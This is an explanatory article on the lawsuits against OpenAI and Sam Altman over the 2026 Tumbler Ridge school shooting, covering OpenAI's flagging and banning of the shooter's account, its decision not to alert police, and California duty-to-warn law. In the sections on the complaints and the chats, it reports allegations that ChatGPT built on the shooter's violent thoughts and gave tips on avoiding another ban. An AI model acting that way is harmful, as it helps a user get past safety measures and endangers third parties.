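# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman

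## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and who is suing whom?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are civil cases in a United States federal court against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They concern a mass shooting on February 10, 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for human review, and OpenAI had closed the account without telling the police. Seven families sued in San Francisco on April 29, 2026 (the April suits). They argue that OpenAI could have prevented the deaths and injuries, and that ChatGPT was a dangerously defective product. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases.

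### The attack

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 and had once attended Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed two people at home and then went to the school. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) received the first call from the school at 1:20 p.m. Pacific time. Officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached, according to the B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release issued the next day. Minutes later they found the shooter dead inside, apparently by suicide.

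Two days after the attack, the B.C. RCMP named the victims in *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Five were pupils who died at the school: Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert, all 12, and Ezekiel Schofield, 13. Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old education assistant, also died there. The shooter's mother, Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and half-brother, Emmett Jacobs, 11, died at home.

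Reports of the death toll differ mostly because some include the shooter, who killed eight people and also died. Reuters reported nine deaths in *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), and the legal news service Mealey's reported eight in *Families* (2026). Some of the earliest reports mistakenly gave ten. On the evening of the attack, the B.C. RCMP announced in *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026) that a wounded victim had died on the way to hospital. She had survived, and the police corrected the count the next day.

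The usual count of the injured is 27, which appears to combine two victims flown to hospital by air ambulance with roughly 25 people taken to the local clinic. The two flown to hospital, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, had serious wounds. On the first evening, police said the larger group had non-life-threatening injuries, but a day later B.C. RCMP said that medical staff had examined the people at the clinic and identified "no discernible physical injuries". So 27 is a fair count of the people who needed attention, but not of gunshot victims. The difference has some legal weight because American courts have generally been more cautious about compensating emotional harm when the plaintiff has no physical injury.

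Police said on February 11 that they believed the shooter had acted alone. The B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that by February 13 investigators were assessing the shooter's online activity and reviewing earlier police contacts. It now looks doubtful that the shooter acted alone, because in October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he had encouraged the shooter and given advice and money. OpenAI is not a party to that criminal case.

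### The families and the defendants

Each of the April suits was brought by one family. *Families of shooting victims file suit*, in the local paper Tumbler RidgeLines, lists the families of the six people who died at the school and the family of Maya Gebala, the 12-year-old who survived. No family sued in April over the two deaths at home.

Maya Gebala and her mother are suing in *M.G. v. Altman*, case number 3:26-cv-03704, which uses Maya's initials because she is a child. Maya had been shot three times and was still in intensive care when the suit began, Reuters reported. She left hospital in October 2026 with a permanently disabling brain injury. Her family had first sued in Canada, in March, but dropped that case in favour of the Californian one.

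Her suit differs in kind from the other six, because she is alive to claim for her own injuries. A person who has died cannot sue, so the law passes the claim to others, and in California it does so in two ways. Close relatives can bring a wrongful-death claim for what they themselves have lost, such as the dead person's companionship and financial support. Separately, the dead person's estate can bring a survival claim, which covers losses that the person suffered before dying and could have sued over. For a child of 12 the financial support is mostly hypothetical, and a wrongful-death claim by the parents is therefore likely to turn on the loss of the child's company. M.G.'s claim, by contrast, can include decades of medical care and lost earnings. (All of this supposes that Californian law governs, which a court may have to decide, since the deaths happened in Canada.)

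On the other side are four defendants. One is Altman in person. The other three are parts of OpenAI:

- OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the group
- OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business. The letters stand for public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.
- OpenAI OpCo, an operating company within the group

Plaintiffs often start by suing several companies in the same corporate group, because an outsider can rarely tell which company employed the people who made a decision or which has the money to pay damages.

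Jay Edelson, whose American firm Edelson represents the families, is working with the Canadian lawyers they had already hired. He told Reuters in April that he planned to file about two dozen more suits. People who were at the school filed thirty on September 2, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. By November there were 41.

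### What the families claim

A lawsuit of this sort begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened, which legal rules they say the defendant broke and what they want from the court. The factual statements in it are allegations. The plaintiffs' lawyers must have a reasonable basis for making them, but nobody has tested them, and the defendant has not yet had to produce documents or answer questions under oath. Some of the allegations about what went on inside OpenAI, for example, come from a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article about the company's internal discussions, which the plaintiffs cite. The article may well be accurate, but it is a newspaper's account of conversations that the families' lawyers did not witness.

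The M.G. complaint has nine counts, which are separate legal claims that can each succeed or fail without the others. Several counts can rest on the same legal theory applied to different conduct. Press accounts of the April suits name four theories but do not list all nine counts. Mealey's listed negligence, strict product liability and breach of California's unfair competition law, and CFJC Today, a British Columbia news outlet, added aiding and abetting.

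| Legal theory | Plain meaning | How the families use it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm | OpenAI did not report the shooter to the police |
| Strict product liability | The maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful | ChatGPT did not challenge the shooter or point her towards real-world help |
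| Aiding and abetting | The defendant knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing | OpenAI and Altman helped the shooter to carry out the attack |
| Unfair competition | The defendant used an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | OpenAI ran its business in a way that the law forbids |

The plaintiffs must prove all four parts of negligence. The first is duty, meaning OpenAI owed a legal obligation to the people at the school, who were strangers to it. The second is breach, meaning OpenAI did less than a reasonable company would have done in its position. The third is causation, meaning the harm would not have happened without the breach and the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognise. The fourth is damage, meaning an actual loss, which nobody will seriously dispute in a case about dead and wounded children. The other three are open to argument.

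Altman wrote to the town in April, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, NPR). The letter expresses regret and arguably concedes that calling the police would have been the better choice. But a company can regret not doing something that the law didn't require, and the two sides dispute whether OpenAI had a legal duty to alert the police.

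Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a ladder collapses because of its design, the injured buyer has to show only that the design was defective and that the defect caused the fall. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product and is present in every copy, unlike a manufacturing fault in a single one. The families could therefore lose the argument about what OpenAI's staff should have done in June 2025 and still win on how the company built ChatGPT. Brumfiel reported that the plaintiffs in the M.G. complaint focus on one model, GPT-4o, and accuse OpenAI of designing it to accept and build on violent thoughts.

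But this theory requires the plaintiffs to first persuade a court that a chatbot's conversation is a product. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that chatbots should not count as defective products and that the real issue is free speech. He also called negligence and defect claims "the new frontier of Internet law", a fair description since courts developed both doctrines decades before the public internet existed.

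Of the plaintiffs' claims, aiding and abetting requires them to prove the most about the defendant's state of mind. Carelessness is not enough. In California, they would generally have to show that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. The families call ChatGPT a "co-conspirator" in the massacre, Futurism reported, but software cannot be a defendant, so they would have to show that OpenAI or Altman had that knowledge and gave that help.

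### What they want from the court

The families are seeking unspecified damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to overhaul its safety practices, Reuters reported. The order would include mandatory rules for reporting users to the police.

Edelson has been more open about the sum in interviews. Speaking of Maya Gebala's injuries, he told CFJC Today that "we'll certainly be asking for more than a billion dollars" and that he expected the jury to send OpenAI a strong message. This is a statement of intent and is not binding. Compensation for even a lifetime of intensive care would fall far short of a billion dollars, so a verdict of that size would almost certainly depend on punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, while for ordinary damages the plaintiffs need only show that their account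 is more likely true than not.

A judge, not a jury, would issue the court order. The request for that order also explains the unfair competition claim, which on its face has little to do with a shooting. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under that statute, but a judge can order a business to stop an unlawful practice. For families who say they want OpenAI to behave differently, such an order could matter more than its limited news coverage suggests.

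### What the judge decides first

When the April suits were filed, OpenAI called the shooting "a tragedy" and said it had already strengthened its safeguards. It responded formally in September 2026 by filing dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. A motion to dismiss is a request to end a case before either side gathers evidence.

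When a motion to dismiss challenges the legal claims, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they could plausibly entitle the plaintiffs to relief. The families allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI has said that the account did not meet its internal criteria for a referral, but at this stage the judge assumes that the families' version is correct. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, such as a claim that OpenAI therefore had a duty to call the police.

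The judge could dismiss a count without finding the families' account false, for example because the law gives no remedy for what they describe. Judges also often let plaintiffs rewrite a defective complaint and try again. If a count survives, the families could demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which is very useful for proving claims about what a company's leaders knew. The court would not yet have found that OpenAI did anything wrong.

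A defendant can also seek dismissal under a rule called forum non conveniens by arguing that a court in another country is much better placed to hear the case. The judge may consider evidence from outside the complaint and can dismiss the case without deciding whether the claims have merit.

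## What did OpenAI see in June 2025, and what did it decide?

About ten days after the attack, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had discussed the shooter months earlier and had chosen not to call the police. The article, archived in the AI Incident Database as *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), draws on both unnamed people familiar with the matter and an OpenAI spokeswoman. OpenAI has since confirmed the outline of the account, but the plaintiffs and the company disagree about what the reviewers concluded and who made the final decision.

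### The flag and the human review

According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, the shooter described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June, and an automated system flagged the posts. OpenAI's first public statement, included in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), gave less detail about the chats. OpenAI said it had identified the account through automated tools and human investigations that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

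More specifically, the plaintiffs allege in the M.G. complaint that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as Bond (2026) reported for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. "Planning" is a damaging word, but the phrase reads like the name of a moderation category, which may well catch people writing violent fiction as well as people preparing an attack. Companies use human reviewers largely to tell the two apart. The phrase is therefore decent evidence of what OpenAI's software was built to look for, but weaker evidence of what the shooter had typed.

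On February 26, 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the next step in a signed letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Solomon had called the company to a meeting in Ottawa that week. According to O'Leary (2026), human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral. The company concluded that the user had broken the policies but that the account did not warrant a referral.

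Those answers are consistent, because a user can break a rule about violent content without being a danger to anybody. Closing the account was not an admission by OpenAI that the shooter was a threat. But it rules out one possible defence, that the flag was a false alarm and nobody at the company saw anything wrong.

The reviewers belonged to what the plaintiffs call OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI told the *Journal* that, under its general procedure, reviewers can themselves refer a user to the police if they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. In this case, the *Journal* reported, the question went up to the company's leaders. Perhaps hard cases always did, or the reviewers may have had less authority in practice than OpenAI's description suggests. The difference matters in judging whether anyone "overruled" the reviewers or whether the decision was never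 theirs to make.

Overwork doesn't fit well as an explanation, because the first account got far more attention than an overworked moderator could have given it. The team that reads ChatGPT's most disturbing messages is tiny and cannot keep up with the volume, according to the summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. That may be a serious problem in general.

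### Who wanted to call the police?

About a dozen employees debated what to do, the *Journal* reported. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian law enforcement, but the leaders decided against it. Fortune (2026), in a story on Altman's later apology, reported that the dozen employees themselves debated the matter and decided not to alert anyone. This small error leaves out what the families care about most, that leaders rejected some employees' calls for a referral.

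The plaintiffs' count of the employees who urged a report to the police has changed. The April suits refer to multiple reviewers. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that by November the plaintiffs were describing two employees who had reviewed the account, believed that the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

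The figures of a dozen, several and two employees may conflict, but more likely they count different people. A dozen employees could have joined the discussion, including two who had done the review and made the recommendation. The *Journal*'s "some employees" could refer to those two. No public account says how opinion was divided. If only two people had studied the chats closely and both wanted to call the police, the leaders rejected the unanimous advice of those who knew the case best. If the other ten had read the same messages and disagreed, the episode looks more like an ordinary judgment call that turned out terribly.

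The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI had confirmed the sequence of events in the *Journal*'s report. OpenAI has indeed acknowledged the flag, the human review, its consideration of a referral, and the ban. But O'Leary's letter doesn't mention employees urging a report, so the main public evidence for that detail is still the newspaper's unnamed sources and the complaints, which may not be independent of those sources.

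The plaintiffs in the September suits say that the recommendation to call the RCMP went to OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, and that this team overruled it. Bond reported that one complaint, by seventh-grade teacher Deidre Rushlow, attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase for something their client believes to be true but does not know first-hand. It is a normal and permitted way to plead facts that only the other side can see, but it also suggests that the plaintiffs did not yet have a document or witness they were willing to cite for the claim.

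OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the allegation "absolutely false". Lehane had no part in the original referral decision, Kwon told NPR, and the investigators do not report to him. They and the legal department report to Kwon. This is an unusually flat denial for a company in litigation, and one side or the other is going to be embarrassed by the internal records if they ever come out. Yet Kwon's quoted statement does not identify the person who made the decision, and denying that Lehane overruled the reviewers is not the same as denying that anybody did. The plaintiffs could be wrong about the name and right about the rest. (They also allege a motive, protecting the company's image, which Kwon rejects as well.)

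### What the threshold required

OpenAI said the chats did not meet its referral standard, which its spokeswoman described to the *Journal* as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, quotes the standard in nearly the same words. It argues that the government should respond by demanding openness from AI companies before it demands more reports to police.

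"Credible" and "imminent" are separate conditions, and OpenAI required both. A threat is credible if there is good reason to believe that the person means it and could carry it out. It is imminent if the person is likely to act soon. If a man has chosen a victim and has the means to hurt her but intends to wait until next year, the threat is credible but not imminent. An attack announced for tonight in what is plainly a scene from a screenplay is not a credible threat, even though the stated time is near.

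In the complaints, the plaintiffs allege that the investigations team found that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". They treat this as a finding that the shooter had crossed OpenAI's line, but the quoted words cover only half of the test. They describe the threat as credible, and "real people" counters the suggestion that the shooter was writing fiction, but nothing in them indicates that the threat was imminent. The reviewers could therefore have been right that the threat was credible and the leaders right that it was not imminent. In that case, the two sides would disagree about much less than their filings suggest.

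Whether an attack was imminent has to be judged by how things looked to the reviewers in June, so the eight months between the ban and the attack only weakly support OpenAI. Nobody knew in June when or whether the shooter would act, and a plan can be close to execution, lapse, and return later.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI has worded the standard in different ways. The spokeswoman had spoken of risk, but O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Planning is narrower, because a person can be dangerous without having written down a plan or told a chatbot about one. In the same letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for a user who "may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence". Presumably the reviewers in June 2025 were looking for those three things or something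 close to them, and chats that were alarming in every other respect could have fallen short of the threshold because the user had not mentioned a date.

This reading is an inference. The public descriptions of the threshold come from OpenAI's representatives after the attack, when they had good reason to choose their words carefully. The written protocol the reviewers used would be better evidence because it would show, for instance, whether "imminent" was defined or each reviewer had to decide what it meant.

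A demanding standard is defensible. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Such visits sometimes go badly, particularly when the person is mentally ill. People also type dark things into ChatGPT for many reasons.

But requiring a threat to be imminent before calling the police fits poorly with closing the account. A company that thinks a threat is credible but not yet urgent can keep watching the user and call the police if the tone changes. Once OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account, it could no longer do this unless it caught the shooter coming back. Under such a rule, a serious threat at an early stage would lead to a ban but no call to the police, and the company would then struggle to notice if the threat became urgent. The families can accept that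 OpenAI applied its threshold correctly and still argue that the threshold was careless.

O'Leary conceded that, under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today. She dated the work on those criteria to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. The date could matter in court. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier practice was negligent, but they do not give the same protection to improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in, say, the autumn of 2025, the plaintiffs could ask why it did not recheck the accounts it had recently closed for violence.

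### After the attack

OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the B.C. RCMP confirmed this in an email to reporters, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), an article on the website of MCAC, a Maryland state security centre. In a statement carried by The Republic, OpenAI described the contact as proactive. That is fair to the extent that the company seems to have approached the RCMP before the press had the story.

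OpenAI was less forthcoming with the province. It met British Columbia officials the day after the attack and did not mention that it had known of worrying chats, according to a provincial statement reported in The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*. The outlet is partisan, but the claim is the province's. The omission looks bad, but the people in the meeting might not have known about the first account, or the company might not yet have matched it to the shooter. Records of who at OpenAI searched for the shooter's name, and when, would probably settle the point.

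O'Leary disclosed the second account in her letter. She wrote that OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but that it had failed to detect the shooter. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI has since also told NPR that it did not know about the second account until after the attack.

So far the evidence for that comes from OpenAI itself. The claim is plausible, and slightly more credible because it is unflattering to the company. O'Leary did not say when the shooter had opened the second account or whether the automated system ever flagged anything in it. The second omission is more important. If the system flagged nothing, the company had a detection problem. If it did flag something, a reviewer may have looked at the shooter's chats again without learning that OpenAI had already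 banned the same person for violence, and the claim that the company "was not aware" of the account would need substantial qualification.

### What the chats contained

For months the public had only the *Journal*'s phrase about scenarios involving gun violence. In September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced the province's lawsuit and said OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That month *Mother Jones* published excerpts from the conversations and reported that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). The magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, was still seeking answers from OpenAI after the story appeared (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says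 Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

OpenAI's reviewers could not have seen some of those excerpts in June 2025. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, so that exchange must have come after the first ban. Messages from the second account may be strong evidence on whether ChatGPT was a defective product, but they are not evidence of what the reviewers should have concluded months earlier. O'Leary limited her account to what OpenAI "could see at that time", and she did not say whether the reviewers had read the first account's whole history or only the messages that the software picked out.

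The difference may soon be easier to judge, because on December 3, 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs released on December 8, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked to keep them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and a U.S. law on stored communications. Corley found none of these persuasive and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, which the province opposed. She withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives and gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing them.

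In her order, Corley also described the user in the logs as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If the shooter wrote that in the first account, the reviewers may have known in June that they were dealing with a troubled teenager. That could have led them to get an adult involved quickly, or to treat the violent scenarios as an unhappy adolescent's fantasies. If the statement came from the second account, the reviewers did not have that information.

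If the released logs are dated and separate the two accounts, readers can compare most of what the shooter wrote before the ban with OpenAI's statement that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The logs will not show which employees read those messages, what they recommended or who turned them down. That evidence, if it exists, is in OpenAI's internal emails and review notes.

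## Did OpenAI have a duty to warn the police or keep the shooter off ChatGPT?

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. A diner who overhears two men planning a murder and doesn't call the police is not liable to the victim's family. The same rule applies to companies. If OpenAI did nothing more in June 2025 than learn something alarming and keep it to itself, the families' main negligence claim fails, however bad the decision looks now.

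The rule that people have no duty to help others doesn't protect those who create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenage listeners racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. One listener forced another driver off the road and killed him. The families make a similar argument, which depends on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. If a court accepts that OpenAI's product made the attack more likely, they may not need an exception to the rule.

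For the silence towards the police, and for the shooter's return on a second account, the families rely on exceptions. They argue that OpenAI had a special relationship with the shooter, like a therapist's with a patient. They also argue that it took on the job of watching for violence and did it carelessly, and that it let a person it knew to be dangerous have a dangerous thing. (All three arguments, as set out here, assume that California law applies.)

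### The therapist's duty

The therapist exception dates from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). On October 27, 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that two months earlier, Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's Berkeley hospital, that he meant to kill her. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Moore's superior then directed that nobody take further steps to detain him, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

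The allegations before the justices were untested, as they are in the OpenAI cases. The justices held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

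Four of the seven justices on the Supreme Court of California joined that opinion in full. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the violence, and he would have dropped the words about what a therapist should have known. Justice Clark and one colleague dissented. Clark feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that therapists would protect themselves by committing more people to hospital.

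The campus police won their part of the case. They knew about the threat and had even detained Poddar, but the court held that they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff and so had no duty to warn her. This precedent is a problem for the families because it means that even specific knowledge of a threat does not create the duty without such a relationship. OpenAI will want the court to compare it to the campus police rather than to Moore.

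California's legislature later narrowed the therapist's duty with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. The notes to the state's model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*, describe the section's purpose as limiting therapists' liability under *Tarasoff*. Under the text in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), nobody can sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient had told the therapist of a serious intention to physically harm one or more people who were "reasonably identifiable". This removed the part of the 1976 rule that was hardest on therapists, liability for dangers they should have spotted but didn't. A state appeal court could therefore write in *Ewing v. Northridge Hospital Medical Center* that therapists do not normally have to warn anyone about a patient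 unless the patient has made a serious threat.

A therapist who receives such a threat can satisfy the law by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, says one of the statute's original aims was to show therapists what would be enough, which they wanted to know. A 2012 bill, reproduced in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012), changed the name of the duty from a duty to warn and protect to a duty to protect. Lawmakers declared that they intended no change of substance.

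Unlike OpenAI's referral threshold, the therapist's test doesn't require violence to be imminent, but it does require a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's threshold referred only to harm "to others". If a patient tells a licensed therapist about a serious plan to kill a named classmate next year, the therapist has to act, but the same words typed into ChatGPT might not have met OpenAI's threshold. A plan to shoot strangers tonight could have met that threshold without requiring a therapist to act.

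### Was ChatGPT the shooter's therapist?

Mark Stacey, whose wife was the education assistant who died at the school, has argued that *Tarasoff* should apply to OpenAI. McIntyre reported that, in a filing on October 29, 2026, Stacey argued that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter, and that OpenAI therefore had a duty like a therapist's to act on its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI and Altman responded in their November 18 motion that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law".

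That is plainly true, but judges created the therapist's duty, and the legislature later protected psychotherapists from most of it through section 43.92. That protection covers only psychotherapists as the state's Evidence Code defines them, largely by their licences and training. Taken literally, OpenAI's answer would put the company outside that protection and leave it exposed to the original 1976 duty, including liability for dangers it should have recognised, if the families can show that the duty applies to a chatbot company.

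Few judges would want OpenAI to owe strangers more than a psychiatrist does. A court willing to extend *Tarasoff* to ChatGPT would probably extend the statute's limits too, at least by analogy, even if its terms don't cover OpenAI. So the licensing argument is unlikely to decide much by itself. Stacey has to show that the relationship between OpenAI and the shooter had the features that made Moore's relationship with Poddar special.

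The comparison to a therapist has some merit. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and according to Judge Corley's order, the user in the logs described herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI clearly expects such conversations. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the day before the April suits, says that ChatGPT gives distressed users details of crisis services, tries to calm the situation, and encourages them to contact mental health professionals or people they trust. But referring users to therapists also suggests that OpenAI does not present itself as one.

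The harder problem is that *Tarasoff* concerned a single professional who had both the relationship and the knowledge, while at OpenAI the two were split. Moore had agreed to treat Poddar, had listened to him, and was trained to judge whether he was dangerous. ChatGPT had the long conversation with the shooter, but software cannot form the kind of professional judgment the court had in mind. The human reviewers allegedly did form a judgment, but they had never dealt with the shooter, who probably didn't know they existed. Stacey needs the court to treat the company as one party that had both the relationship and the knowledge.

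If the court does that, the families' facts are quite strong, at least as pleaded. They allege that two OpenAI reviewers saw the danger, so they do not have to argue that the company should have seen it. That would satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrower version of the rule. It also distinguishes these cases from the one over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where OpenAI is making a similar argument. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what that gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It is much harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known here, because its own staff had reviewed the account and closed it for breaking the company's rules on violence.

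More recent California decisions are less favorable to Stacey. In *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a student at the University of California, Los Angeles stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory after university staff learned of his delusions about other students. The state Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students during activities tied to the curriculum, and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence during those activities. The court explained that in special relationships, one party tends to depend on the other for protection, and the second has some control over the first's welfare. These relationships also tend to have boundaries, so the duty is owed to a limited group and not to the public at large. Often the party in control also benefits from the relationship, as a university does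 from its students.

OpenAI had no relationship of this sort with the pupils at Tumbler Ridge. They did not depend on it for their safety, and it had no control over their school. The families must therefore rely only on its relationship with the shooter, and courts usually ask how far the defendant could control the dangerous person. OpenAI could cut off the shooter's access to ChatGPT, but it could not keep her away from the school. A therapist also has little control over an outpatient's movements, so the lack of control may not defeat the families' claim. But in *Tarasoff* the therapist's professional relationship with the patient made up for that lack, and OpenAI says it never had such a relationship with the shooter.

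*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) is probably a bigger obstacle. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national body, and the US Olympic Committee. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim against USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could bar them. It rejected the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had power over USA Taekwondo but no sufficient tie to the coach or the athletes. The Supreme Court agreed about the Olympic Committee and held that a plaintiff must first establish a special relationship or some other recognised source of a duty to protect. Courts then consider policy only to decide whether to limit or eliminate that duty.

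The policy considerations come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who cut his hand on a broken tap, and lawyers call them the Rowland factors. Courts ask:

- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered harm
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with the harm
- how much moral blame attaches to that conduct
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm
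- what burden a duty would put on the defendant and the community
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost

Several of these factors favor the families, who allege that OpenAI's staff foresaw violence, that calling the police would have placed almost no burden on the company, and that its leaders refused to call. But under *Brown*, these factors cannot create a duty, and the court will weigh them only if the families first prove a special relationship.

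The factors are also less one-sided than this case alone suggests, because a court applies them to a whole category of conduct. It would ask whether AI companies in general should have to report alarming users, and O'Leary wrote of "hundreds of millions of users" in her letter to the Canadian government. If reviewers judged one user in 100,000 to be a credible threat, a company would make a thousand police reports for every hundred million users. Requiring that many reports may be justified, but it is a much larger demand than requiring a call about one teenager.

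There is also a federal precedent on websites. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a young man who died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he met on a social site. His mother pointed out that the site had recommended drug-related groups to its users and had emailed her son when the dealer replied to his post. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from the San Francisco federal court, held that the site owed him no duty of care because it treated a post about heroin just as it treated a post about gardening. The judges thought no website could function if such neutral tools created a duty.

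ChatGPT is much less neutral than a message board. The site in *Dyroff* passed messages between two users, whereas ChatGPT wrote its own replies to what the shooter typed. This difference helps the families most with their claim that those replies made matters worse. It helps less with their claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, because the Ninth Circuit did not think that running an online service was enough to make the operator responsible for its users' safety.

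Under current law, OpenAI has the stronger argument on whether there was a special relationship. The families are asking a federal trial judge to recognise a new kind of relationship under state law, and federal judges are usually reluctant to do that before the state's own courts have. The families could still win this point, because the category is not closed and the California Supreme Court enlarged it in 2018. But that case involved a university with classrooms, staff and enrolled students, and the university's duty covered only those students.

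### Were the pupils "reasonably identifiable"?

Even if the court treated OpenAI as a kind of therapist, the families would probably still have to meet the other requirement of section 43.92, that the victims were reasonably identifiable when the shooter typed the messages.

The shooter did not have to name anyone to identify a victim. The *Tarasoff* majority said that a therapist need not interrogate a patient or investigate to find out who the victim is, but that sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal it. Somebody who threatens "my ex-wife," for example, has identified a person. The statute also refers to "victims," so a threat against "the night shift at the plant" arguably identifies a group of victims.

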